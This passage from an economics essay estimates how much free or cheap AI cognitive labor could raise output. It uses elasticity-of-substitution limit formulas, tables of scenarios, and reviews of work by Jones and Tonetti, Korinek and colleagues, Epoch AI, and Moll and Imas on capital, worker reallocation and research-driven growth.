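| Mid-2027 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 15.5% |

In mid-2026 the scenarios differ by about 0.1 percentage points, which no productivity statistic can detect, so data from that period are very weak evidence about which scenario the economy is following. The same data are evidence against any claim that AI has already raised output by several percent.

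Earlier technologies also started slowly. US and European factories gained little from electricity for about thirty years, as Aghion and Bunel describe. Owners at first kept the layout of a water-powered mill, with machines lined up along one central rotating shaft. Productivity rose after small electric motors powered each machine separately, which let factories arrange the machines in the order of the work. A slow start doesn't rule out a large effect later, but it doesn't make one more likely, since technologies that never have much effect also start this way.

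The speed of adoption is more informative at this stage. A survey cited by The Nightly found that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up by about a third from 31 percent a year earlier. In the first year after mid-2026, the fraction of suitable work done with AI rises by about a quarter in the modest scenario, by more than half in the middle one, and by almost 90 percent in the extreme one. The growth in users falls between the modest and middle scenarios, but the comparison is loose. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user just like someone who hands most of a job to AI agents, so the amount of work done with AI could grow quickly even if the number of users grew slowly.

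By 2028, productivity figures should help distinguish the paths. In the year to mid-2028, the extreme path would add about 3 percentage points to TFP growth, and the middle path about 0.7. The extreme path's effect would be obvious, since TFP in US private business grew by only 0.8 percent in 2025. The middle path would probably take several years of data to confirm, and the modest path's effect might never be detectable.

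## If thinking cost nothing and nothing else changed

To estimate the gain from free thinking, we need to know how thinking's share of spending changes as its price falls to zero. In the simplest case, the economy keeps the same carpenters, trucks, machines, land and power stations, and the people who used to sell their thinking stay idle. In reality, many of them would find other work and firms would build more equipment, so this case measures only the value of the additional thinking.

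### Deriving the limit

Divide everything that goes into production into thinking (T) and all other inputs (X), such as physical work, machines and land. Economists usually combine two such groups with a formula that keeps the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same at every price. When σ is 0.5, the formula is simple:

1 / Y = a / T + b / X

Here Y is output, and a and b are constants. If we measure output in units that make Y equal 1 today, then in a competitive market a/T is the share of income that pays for thinking, s, and b/X is the remaining share, 1 − s. As the amount of thinking grows without limit, a/T shrinks to zero. 1/Y then falls to b/X, which is 1 − s, so output rises to 1 / (1 − s) times its original level.

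If s is measured by counting people in cognitive occupations, it is 37.4 percent of GDP before rounding, so output rises to 1 / (1 − 0.374), or 1.60 times its original level. Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when one step is sped up. If a step takes 37.4 percent of the running time, making it instantaneous lets the whole program run 1.6 times as fast.

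For other values of σ, the formula is

Y^ρ = a × T^ρ + b × X^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks to zero as T grows. The other term made up a fraction 1 − s of the original Y^ρ, and it is now all that remains. Solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive this result by separating the tasks that machines become infinitely productive at from the tasks that stay the same. The table applies the formula to three cost shares to illustrate how it behaves. The figures are not forecasts.

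| σ | Software only (2% of GDP) | People in cognitive occupations (37.4%) | Cognitive tasks in all jobs (48%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 2.98 | 4.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 6.51 | 13.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 68 | 360 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0, production would need thinking and other inputs in fixed proportions, so extra thinking would add nothing. At σ = 1, thinking keeps the same share of spending however abundant it becomes, so output grows as long as the supply of thinking does. Between these cases, output rises by 12 percent at σ = 0.2, by 60 percent at 0.5, and to six and a half times its original level at 0.8. Uncertainty about the cognitive share matters much less than uncertainty about σ.

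The gain is 12 percent, less than the 37 percent of GDP now paid for thinking, because wages are payments from some people to others. Saving them raises output only if the people who earned them produce something else, and in this scenario they are idle.

The money that used to pay for thinking goes to the suppliers of inputs that are still scarce, such as carpenters, landowners and the owners of machines. At σ = 0.2, the economy grows by 12 percent and their share of it rises from 62.6 percent to 100 percent, so their income rises by about 80 percent. At σ = 0.5, their income rises to more than two and a half times its original level. In both cases, the people who sold their thinking earn nothing from work.

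### Infinite software and free cognitive labor

Jones and Tonetti first apply the formula to software, which they put at about 2 percent of GDP. If the tasks software now does became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2 percent, or roughly $650 billion a year, at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. When the share of GDP is small, the gain is approximately σ / (1 − σ) times that share, so it is about equal to the share at σ = 0.5 and about three times the share at σ = 0.75.

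The 2 percent is based on the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies. It leaves out most of the programmers banks and manufacturers employ to write their own software. The example also assumes that software keeps doing the same tasks. If free software could also prepare accounts or design bridges, it would replace work outside the 2 percent.

The idea of weak links comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a few rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold and leaked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory of production, in which one bad component can ruin the value of all the others.

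Jones uses computers as evidence that weak links matter. Each of us has access to about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve a system of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations to solve and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are cognitive labor, though, so free cognitive labor would remove this weak link. The history of computing is therefore better evidence about the effects of abundant calculation than about those of abundant judgment.

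Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work earns one-third of GDP, half of labor's share. They report that output would rise 18 percent at σ = 0.3, although the exact arithmetic gives 19 percent. Output would rise 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75.

In the version of Jones's essay on the subject published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, GDP rises by 19 percent when AI replaces all cognitive labor, which amounts to 50 percent of economic inputs. The journal's managing editor describes this calculation in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). According to Thinking A.I.des' *The Compounding Fail*, a critical blog post drafted with the help of AI, an earlier version put the gain at roughly 50 percent over a decade, which would be about 4.1 percent a year.

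The limit formula gives both 19 percent and 50 percent from ordinary inputs. A share of one-half with σ at 0.2 gives 19 percent, as does a share of one-third with σ at 0.3. A share of one-third with σ at 0.5 gives exactly 50 percent. The two versions may therefore differ only in their assumptions about substitution. The 19 percent figure is the better one to quote for the essay because it comes from the published text, but it is no more firmly established than the 50 percent figure.

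Even a small share of tasks left to people can limit output. Jones and Tonetti imagine machines doing 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity while people do the other 5 percent, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Output would rise to 3.6 times its original level at σ = 0.3 and 20 times at σ = 0.5.

### Why abundance helps less than scarcity hurts

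Under Hulten's theorem, if doubling the supply of something raises output by a certain factor, halving it lowers output by the same factor. In Baqaee and Farhi's 2019 extension, halving the supply of a complement lowers output by a larger factor than doubling it raises output, because a complement's share of spending rises as it becomes scarce and falls as it becomes abundant.

We can see the effect by changing only the amount of thinking in the formula above and keeping the starting share at 37.4 percent.

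| Amount of thinking | Output at σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half as much | 0.62 times | 0.73 times | 0.76 times | 0.77 times |
| Twice as much | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| 10 times | 1.12 | 1.51 | 2.04 | 2.37 |
| 1,000 times | 1.12 | 1.60 | 4.35 | 13.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.12 | 1.60 | 6.51 | no limit |

At σ = 1 the share stays constant, and the effects of halving and doubling the amount of thinking, shown in the first two rows, cancel out because 0.77 times 1.30 is about 1. At σ = 0.2, halving it would reduce output by 38 percent, while doubling it would raise output by only 11 percent.

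The table also shows that when σ is low, very cheap thinking raises output almost as much as free thinking. At σ = 0.5, ten times as much thinking raises output by 51 percent, out of a possible 60 percent. At σ = 0.2, doubling the supply is nearly enough to reach the limit. AI could supply that much thinking even though it needs chips and electricity, so a price of zero is a reasonable simplification in these cases.

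At σ = 0.8, ten times as much thinking only doubles output, and even a million times as much would raise it to 6.0 times its original level, still short of the limit of 6.5. Long before thinking grew that much, the computing it needs would take scarce resources from the rest of the economy. The very large numbers in the first table are mathematically correct, but the real supply of thinking may never be large enough to bring output close to them.

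### What economists know about σ

No one has measured how easily an economy could substitute thinking for everything else it needs. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 mainly on studies of how readily firms substitute machines for workers. Gechert and co-authors (2022) reviewed many such studies and argued for an average of 0.3. Young (2025) found values of 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7.

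In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ between tasks should be lower than these estimates. When wages rise, a firm can shift toward products that need less labor and give some of its workers' tasks to machines. The estimates reflect both responses, but only the first depends on σ between tasks. Anders Humlum estimated a value near 0.5 from Danish firms that adopted industrial robots.

All this evidence concerns machines and workers, while free thinking would change the balance between cognitive work, such as producing drawings, and physical work, such as carpentry. Computers may be a closer comparison, because they made calculation very cheap. Jones and Tonetti say the fall in computers' share of income since 2000 is what an elasticity below 1 would produce. But in US private business that share had risen from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper quickly.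 Firms were apparently finding new uses for computers fast enough to outweigh the fall in price.

*AI and Scale* (2026) also suggests that elasticities can change. It models firms that pay a fixed cost to train a computer vision system and then a small cost each time they use it. The elasticity of substitution between workers and AI starts above 1 and later falls below it, so labor's share of income first shrinks and then recovers. The limit formula can't use this elasticity because it needs the one between tasks. Epoch AI's preferred value of 10 is an elasticity between tasks, and if it were right, the formula would set no limit on output.

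Researchers infer σ from ordinary differences in wages and prices. A price of zero is far outside that range, and σ might be higher or lower there. It could fall once firms have used up the obvious ways of replacing materials and labor with better planning. For example, a workshop can waste less timber by planning its cuts more carefully, but once it wastes none, more planning cannot reduce waste further. σ could also rise over time, because firms can reorganize in ways that would not be worthwhile for a temporary 10 percent saving.

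The total gain can be very different if σ changes along the way. Suppose σ is 0.8 until the economy has ten times as much thinking as today, and 0.2 from then on. Output would level off at about 2.2 times its original level, instead of the 6.5 times it would reach if σ stayed at 0.8. If σ started at 0.2 and then rose to 0.8, the total gain would still be only about 12 percent, because thinking's share of spending would have fallen almost to zero before the change. Only a later rise to 1 or above would remove the limit. We could therefore learn a lot about later gains from the effects of the first large price cuts.

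### Redesigning production around free thinking

The limit formula assumes that the remaining tasks stay the same and that people and machines do them no better than before. This is its most questionable assumption, because unlimited engineering could change how production works. The designers at the staircase workshop might develop a staircase that arrives in numbered pieces and takes one fitter a morning to install, so the same crew could install several times as many.

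Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti's full model, in which new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, Coey argues, companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because improvements there would be worth the most. Coey also points out that in the model, either a person or a machine does each task. If people instead did the bottleneck tasks together with AI, better AI would speed up those tasks too. And a model fitted to several decades of data may miss what has changed in the past few years.

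Such improvements could be worth a great deal because, once thinking is unlimited, output is proportional to the other inputs, and using them better raises output by the same percentage. If redesign let the same fitters, machines and land produce 50 percent more, output at σ = 0.5 would be 1.6 × 1.5, or 2.4 times its original level. However, σ measures how far better planning can replace physical work, so it already includes some of this effect, and adding all the gains from redesign would count some of them twice. More carefully stated, the objection is that σ is higher when firms have decades to rebuild than when they have a year.

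Jones and Tonetti allow for part of this. They keep the set of tasks fixed but let people invent new procedures for them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The limit formula leaves out new procedures for the scarce tasks, but the full model includes them.

Their history of US business also gives the objection some support. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If machines had kept improving but taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would have been lost. Making machines better at a fixed set of tasks brought little growth, as the limit formula would suggest. Most of the growth came from giving machines tasks that had held production back, which the formula rules out.

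That estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did in different years. At σ = 0.1, the lost growth is at least 57 percent instead of 87 percent. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the calculation no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people.

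The main reply to the objection is that redesign takes time and physical resources. A factory would have to make the pieces of the new staircase, and someone would have to assemble them. In a 2025 talk, Jones said that earlier technologies took decades to affect output because firms had to change their factories and how they organized work. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that the move to factories built around electric power was "long-delayed and far from automatic." The move was not complete until the 1940s, about 70 years after Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting.

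If thinking were free, some of that work would go faster. With unlimited engineering advice, factory owners around 1900 might have learned immediately how to rearrange their machines. They would still have needed new buildings, and many would have waited until the old ones wore out. Some weak links would also remain after any redesign. Builders with better plans can fit more homes on a plot of land, but they can't create more land, and people who want to watch a human soccer player won't accept a better-designed substitute.

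The disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly machines can take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) calls much of Jones's reasoning sensible but predicts faster automation than any of his scenarios allow. The case for weak links is strong for the first few years after thinking became free, because firms would still be using their existing buildings and equipment. With σ between 0.2 and 0.5, the gain would be 12 to 60 percent, or about $4 trillion to $19 trillion a year. That range is probably too low over several decades, because firms would have time to rebuild around whatever was still scarce.

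## If displaced workers and new capital are put to use

Output would rise by 12 to 60 percent if displaced cognitive workers, who make up about six in ten US workers, stayed idle and nobody built more equipment. If they all took up physical work, output at σ = 0.5 would be about 2.1 times its starting level instead of 1.6. If firms then built the machines and buildings for them to use, output would be about 7 times its starting level. That would require roughly seven times as much capital as exists today, which would take a long time to build.

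### Moving the workers

The calculation uses the shares in Korinek and colleagues, which are 37.4 percent of GDP for cognitive labor, 22.6 percent for other labor and 40 percent for capital. If output and all three inputs equal 1 today, then at σ = 0.5

1 / Y = 0.374 / T + 0.226 / L + 0.40 / K

where T is thinking, L is physical labor and K is capital. Free thinking removes the first term. With L and K unchanged, 1/Y is 0.626, which gives the 1.6 of the simplest case.

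Cognitive workers are 62.4 percent of the workforce and everyone else is 37.6 percent. When all of them change jobs, physical labor grows from 37.6 to 100 percent of the workforce, or to 2.66 times its original amount:

1 / Y = 0.226 / 2.66 + 0.40 = 0.485

Output is therefore 2.06 times its starting level. That is only 29 percent more than when the former thinkers were idle, even though the economy has 166 percent more physical workers, because everyone shares the same equipment. If the staircase workshop retrained its designer and its bookkeeper as fitters, they would spend much of the day waiting for the saws and the van.

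The average worker would also earn about 40 percent less than today, even though output would have doubled. Capital would receive more than 80 percent of all income.

### Adding capital

Once the workers have moved, equipment is scarce and an extra machine earns more than four times what it earns today, so firms have a strong reason to build more. The output gained this way comes from capital deepening. Each new machine adds less than the one before, and firms stop building for this reason once the return is back to normal.

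In this formula an extra unit of capital adds 0.40 × (Y/K)² to output. Today that is 0.40, since Y and K both equal 1. The return is therefore normal again when capital and output have grown by the same factor, so we can replace K with Y:

1 / Y = 0.085 + 0.40 / Y

Moving the last term to the left gives 0.60 / Y = 0.085, so Y is about 7.1. Putting a capital stock of 7.1 into the original formula gives the same output, which confirms the result. Labor's share of income is back at 60 percent, and the average worker earns about seven times as much as today. The same retrained workers would be much poorer or much richer than before, depending on whether the equipment had arrived.

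The figures in Korinek and colleagues imply a capital stock of about 3.5 times yearly GDP, or about $112 trillion. Expanding it to seven times that size would mean adding about $680 trillion of machines, buildings and computers, equal to 21 years of the country's current output.

The next table repeats both steps for other values of σ. Capital in the last column grows by the same factor as output.

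| σ | Workers idle, capital fixed | All workers moved, capital fixed | All workers moved, capital adjusted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 26 |

Even if σ were zero, so that extra thinking was of no use, the figure in the last column would be 2.66, because the economy would have 2.66 times as many people doing physical work, with equipment to match. At low values of σ, most of the long-run gain comes from former thinkers moving into physical work, and little comes from better or more plentiful thinking.

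The result is also sensitive to assumptions that barely matter while capital is fixed. If only half of the displaced workers found physical work, output would be 1.9 times its starting level before capital adjusted and 4.9 times afterward. If we instead use Bouquet and Sheffi's task data, in which thinking accounts for 71 percent of hours and 80 percent of pay, the two figures are 2.3 and 17.

Land also limits output, because the 40 percent that goes to capital includes rent on land, and nobody can build more land. If land earned 5 of those 40 points and its supply stayed fixed, output would level off at 4.8 times its starting level. The calculation also assumes that a former accountant lays roofs as well as a roofer does. The sevenfold increase is best read as the usual model's result under generous assumptions about everything except σ.

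### Epoch AI's estimate for remote work

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for work that people can do entirely from home. It combined remote and other labor in the same kind of formula, with a remote share of 34 percent, and increased the amount of remote labor by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It estimated that tens of billions of digital workers in data centers could supply this labor, and assumed that about half of the people they displaced would move to other work. GDP roughly doubles at σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at σ = 10. If these increases took a decade, GDP would grow by more than 7 percent a year in the first case and more than 25 percent in the second.

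We can check the lower figure. If half of the remote workers change jobs, other labor grows from 66 to 83 percent of the workforce, a factor of 1.26. With unlimited remote labor, output is then 1.26 / 0.66, or 1.9, times its starting level.

Epoch AI's formula leaves out machines and buildings. This is equivalent to giving every displaced worker the usual amount of equipment, so even its cautious case belongs in the last column of the table above. Adding capital with a 40 percent share of GDP and holding it fixed would reduce the cautious result from 1.9 to 1.4. The cautious result is 1.9 rather than 7.1 because, in that case, a smaller share of work is automated and half of displaced workers never find another job.

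The tenfold figure depends on σ being far above 1, and Epoch AI offers two kinds of evidence for that. The first comes from the pandemic. US GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though roughly a third of workers had switched to working from home and millions of others had stopped working. Fitting the formula to such data gave a σ of 12.9, which Epoch AI says to take "with a huge grain of salt." The second is a review of 682 estimates of how easily college-educated workers can replace less educated ones. Most were between 1 and 3, and the review's correction for selective publication raised the likely value to about 4.

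Neither kind of evidence fits the question well. People who went home in 2020 mostly kept doing the same tasks, while others kept stocking shelves and driving trucks, so the episode is weak evidence on whether more analysis could replace a truck driver. Educated and less educated workers all do a mix of mental and physical work, and a graduate can stock shelves if necessary, so the two groups are easier to substitute for each other than mental and physical tasks are.

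Epoch AI argues that automating remote work would have a large effect even if much more work was remote all along. That is correct, but with a remote share of 60 percent and σ at 0.5, the same method gives a factor of 4.4 rather than ten.

At σ = 10, the result also depends heavily on the assumed number of digital workers, because remote labor can replace nearly everything else and output grows almost in proportion to it. If remote work initially accounts for 34 percent of pay, a hundredfold increase in remote labor gives about 30 times today's output, and a thousandfold increase gives about 300 times. The supply of chips, power and building sites would limit output long before it reached those levels.

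### Changing occupations

Moving 62 percent of the workforce would be unprecedented in the US labor market. In the household survey that Korinek and colleagues use, 0.84 percent of cognitive workers became unemployed in an average month between 2010 and 2019. Of those who found a new job, 19 percent took one outside the cognitive occupations. These rates imply that a little over 1 percent of the workforce moved from cognitive to other occupations through unemployment each year, before subtracting those who moved the other way.

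Demand for fitters and electricians would draw workers into those trades faster than that, but they might not be the people who lost their jobs. Among the unemployed, sales and office workers moved to other occupations 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for managers and professionals. Korinek and colleagues assume that a cognitive worker's search is only 17 percent as effective for other kinds of job as it is within cognitive work. They lower this to 4 percent in their extreme scenario, because a large share of cognitive workers would be looking at the same time for jobs that employers had not yet created.

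Young people can adjust without retraining by choosing a different first job. But a working life lasts around forty years, so even if one new worker entered physical work for every cognitive worker who retired, only about a quarter of the shift from cognitive to physical work would happen in ten years.

The delay reduces output even when far fewer people have to move. If pay in cognitive occupations adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, so that almost everyone stayed employed, GDP would gain 36.6 percent by 2030 instead of 32.4 percent, but workers in those occupations would earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. Pay cuts can't prevent unemployment when cognitive labor is free, because no wage is low enough to compete.

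### Saving and building

Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its return. This is half the long-run figure from an earlier model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, in which the economy takes decades to settle. They say it is still a larger increase than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They lean toward a high value because AI mainly needs computers, which investors around the world can finance and have running within a year or two.

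The choice affects wages more than output. In the extreme scenario, lowering the response from 3 to 1 reduces the gain in GDP by 2030 from 32 to 21 percent and moves the average wage from 10 percent above its path without AI to 9 percent below it. With unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher.

The next table applies the same assumption to free cognitive labor, with σ at 0.5 and all workers in physical jobs. These changes are far larger than those the assumption was meant for, so the figures only show how output and pay depend on the response of capital.

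| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its return | Capital | Output | Average pay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1 times | 2.1 times | 0.6 times |
| 1% | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 6% | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| No limit | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The table gives no dates because they depend on how much of its output the economy invests. Using the numbers in Korinek and colleagues, investing about 24 percent of GDP replaces the 5 percent of capital that wears out each year and lets the stock grow by 2 percent, in step with output. If the economy kept investing 24 percent after thinking became free, and every worker changed jobs on the first day, output would be 3.8 times its starting level after ten years, but capital would take about 39 years to grow sevenfold. Investing half of output would shorten those 39 years to about 12.

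Investment on that scale is physically difficult as well as expensive. Construction crews, cement plants and power lines are scarce at first, and some of the new capital has to go into expanding their supply. Free engineering would shorten the planning, but concrete would still take time to set, and factories would have to expand before they could supply enough transformers.

### The computers that AI needs

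The computers that run real AI compete with other equipment for investment. Suppose an hour of thinking costs $2, a thirtieth of today's $60. At σ = 0.5, thinking's share of spending is proportional to the square root of its price, so it falls from 37.4 to 6.8 percent. Once workers and capital had adjusted, output would be about 6.3 times its starting level instead of 7.1.

Treating the price as zero is still a fair approximation, but less so than when nothing else adjusts. In this larger economy, firms would use about 34 times as much thinking as today and spend nearly $14 trillion a year on it, more than 40 percent of present GDP. Almost all of the money would go to chips, data centers and electricity. The price would have to stay at $2 while the industry grew to that size, which is doubtful if factories and power plants can't expand fast enough.

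Firms also have to invest in computers before they get any output from them. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected growth to be delayed partly because firms would move money into computing, which would add to GDP only once productivity improved. Building data centers also adds to GDP, but it does not raise total investment if the money would otherwise have paid for houses or delivery vans.

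### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" about AI and accept that its abilities are growing explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, and they stress that even this is highly uncertain and not a forecast. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent.

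Moll and Imas don't dispute that standard theory allows explosive growth. Ordinarily, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are too few workers to run them. If machines can do the workers' tasks too, that limit disappears, and an undergraduate textbook model with ordinary-looking numbers produces explosive growth. Moll and Imas argue that this happens only if several conditions hold at once. Three concern adoption, spending and investment. The other two are that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy too much value and that AI greatly speeds up research.

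The adoption condition is that automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. Rapid gains in AI capability are not enough if hospitals and builders take years to reorganize. A slow start is hard to make up for, because a country that grows at 2 percent a year for the first five years has to grow faster later to reach the same level of income.

People must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI takes over. Moll and Imas list what could prevent this, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services that customers value because a person provides them. This is the weak-links argument applied to what people buy. When tax advice is free, people spend the money they save on child care, restaurant meals and homes in good locations, and economic growth then depends on how fast the supply of those can grow.

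Firms will invest in new capacity only if someone will buy the output. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the work, workers have no income. The machines could make 10,000 units, but their owners want only 200 in total, so output falls and nobody builds more machines.

That example assumes that owners have limited wants and machines do everything. If only cognitive labor is free, people still do the physical work, and in the two-step calculation their share of income eventually returns to 60 percent. The danger comes earlier, after workers have moved but before capital has arrived, when labor's share is under 20 percent. Owners would then have to do most of the spending, whether on consumption or investment. A related problem, raised by Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) in *Transformative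 AI and demand bottlenecks*, is that large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment, so the consumer market could become too small to reward further AI innovation.

Under the fast forecasts, becoming ten times as rich in 15 years would make people 7.4 times as rich as ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would. That is slightly more than the whole gain from free thinking in the two-step calculation at σ = 0.5, after every displaced worker has moved and capital has fully caught up. By contrast, 15 years of growth at 4.5 percent would leave people about 44 percent richer than ordinary growth would. Free thinking could produce that gain with no new capital and with many of the displaced workers still idle.

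Investment is the hardest part to speed up. If each dollar of capital produces as much as it does now, growth of 10 percent a year requires investing about 52 percent of GDP. The economy must add 10 percent to the capital stock each year and replace the 5 percent that wears out. Growth of 4.5 percent requires investing about 33 percent of GDP, which is high but much less extreme.

### The reply from those who expect faster change

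The best reply is that growth can reach double digits long before the economy has finished adjusting. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations with GATE, the group's model of AI automation and economic growth. In the default version, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. Epoch AI had expected rapid growth but was surprised by how early it appeared. If the model is right, growth can speed up this much before AI reaches every messy job.

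The two-step calculation supports part of this. Just after the workers have moved, a dollar of capital produces about twice what it does today. Investing an ordinary 24 percent of GDP would then make output grow nearly 8 percent a year, and investing 35 percent would raise growth well above 10 percent. High returns would encourage more investment, and foreign savers could add to the total. But growth would slow as capital became less scarce, so a few years of double-digit growth are much easier to reach than 15 in a row.

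AI companies are already investing as if they expected large returns. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarizes a study that estimates their spending would be rational if the AI sector's productivity rose by about 170 percent. That rise would raise GDP by 5 percentage points by 2030 in the moderate case, and by up to 58 points if further booms followed. Windfall Trust considers the moderate case the most useful. The spending shows that capital can move quickly into computing, but the companies may be mistaken about the returns, and a sevenfold expansion needs other kinds of capital besides data centers.

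In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. They could copy methods that others had already developed, and free cognitive labor might give a rich country a similar supply of ready-made designs. But countries that are catching up also start with little capital, so each new road or factory adds a lot to output. The United States would get similar gains from new capital only if free cognitive labor made its existing capital relatively scarce, as it does in the first step of the calculation.

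In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner that US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, MacAskill's side can expect to profit if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent, so taking the bet doesn't mean they think explosive growth is likely.

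## If cheap thinking speeds up research

The estimates above count research as an ordinary expense. The US spends about 3.5 percent of GDP on it, or roughly $1.1 trillion a year. If research became free and unlimited and nothing else changed, the limit formula with σ at 0.5 implies that output would rise by 3.6 percent. That is almost certainly far too low, because the formula counts a discovery as if it were useful only once and to one client, like a contract review.

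Charles Jones (2025) contrasts ideas with ordinary goods. An hour of a surgeon's time can help only one patient, but any number of factories can use the design of the Covid vaccine at once and keep using it. An hour that the designer at the staircase workshop spends pricing a job benefits one customer, but if that hour instead produces a joint that needs half the timber, every workshop that hears of it can save timber for as long as people build stairs. Research can therefore raise output everywhere and permanently. Share-based estimates leave this out, which is probably their largest omission.

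### How ideas accumulate

Economists usually describe research with an equation for the growth of ideas, which Korinek and colleagues write as

g = ν × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

Here g is the growth rate of ideas, A is the stock of existing ideas, R is the amount of research, and ν is a constant. More research makes ideas grow faster. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that doubling research less than doubles the rate of discovery, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is less than 1, so A has a negative exponent, and each further 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas is harder to achieve than the one before.

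*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), as quoted in FAI's *the limits to explosive growth*, found that US research productivity falls by half every 13 years. The US therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5 percent a year, to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

A one-time increase in research therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily. If a country doubled its research compared with its previous path, ideas would at first accumulate up to twice as fast. The larger stock of ideas would then make further discoveries harder, until growth returned to its old rate. Korinek and colleagues use Bloom and co-authors' findings to estimate the lasting effect. Each 1 percent of extra research eventually adds about 0.35 percent to the stock of ideas, so doubling research adds about 27 percent.

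### A third more research by 2030

Korinek and colleagues assume that research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so its budget grows by the same percentage as the economy. In their extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher because of AI. Research input is therefore also 32 percent higher, or 0.28 in logarithms. The long-run effect on ideas is

0.28 × 0.35 = 0.098

or about 10 percent. By 2030, however, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

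The early effect is small because the extra research speeds up an already slow process. The model's stock of ideas normally grows by about 1 percent a year, so a third more research adds about a third of a percentage point a year, and research reaches that level only at the end of the period. If research stayed there and λ were 1, the stock of ideas would take a little over 20 years to get halfway to its new level. The effect on TFP is even smaller because ideas in this model make workers more productive, which raises TFP only in proportion to the labor share.

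Korinek and colleagues call these effects "likely a lower bound." In their model, discoveries make people more productive but do not automate any of their tasks. Each scenario also takes improvements in AI as given, so discoveries do not lead to better AI.

### When discoveries also automate work

Jones and Tonetti add a link from discoveries to automation. In their model, new ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. The extra output then funds more research, which leads to better machines, a cycle they call a flywheel.

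In the first of two simulations, machines' productivity at a given task keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in US private business since 1950. In the latest full version of the paper, from March 2026, income per person is about 3 percent above its initial trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060. The January version's figures, which people still quote, were 4 and 19 percent. A chart in Jones's May talk shows gains of 4 and 15 percent, apparently for the same years. Growth speeds up very slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 in the March version.

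In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060. In the May update, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The update also raised the last income figure marked on the chart from 7.4 to 23.5 times the initial trend, so results this close to an explosion are very sensitive to small changes in the model.

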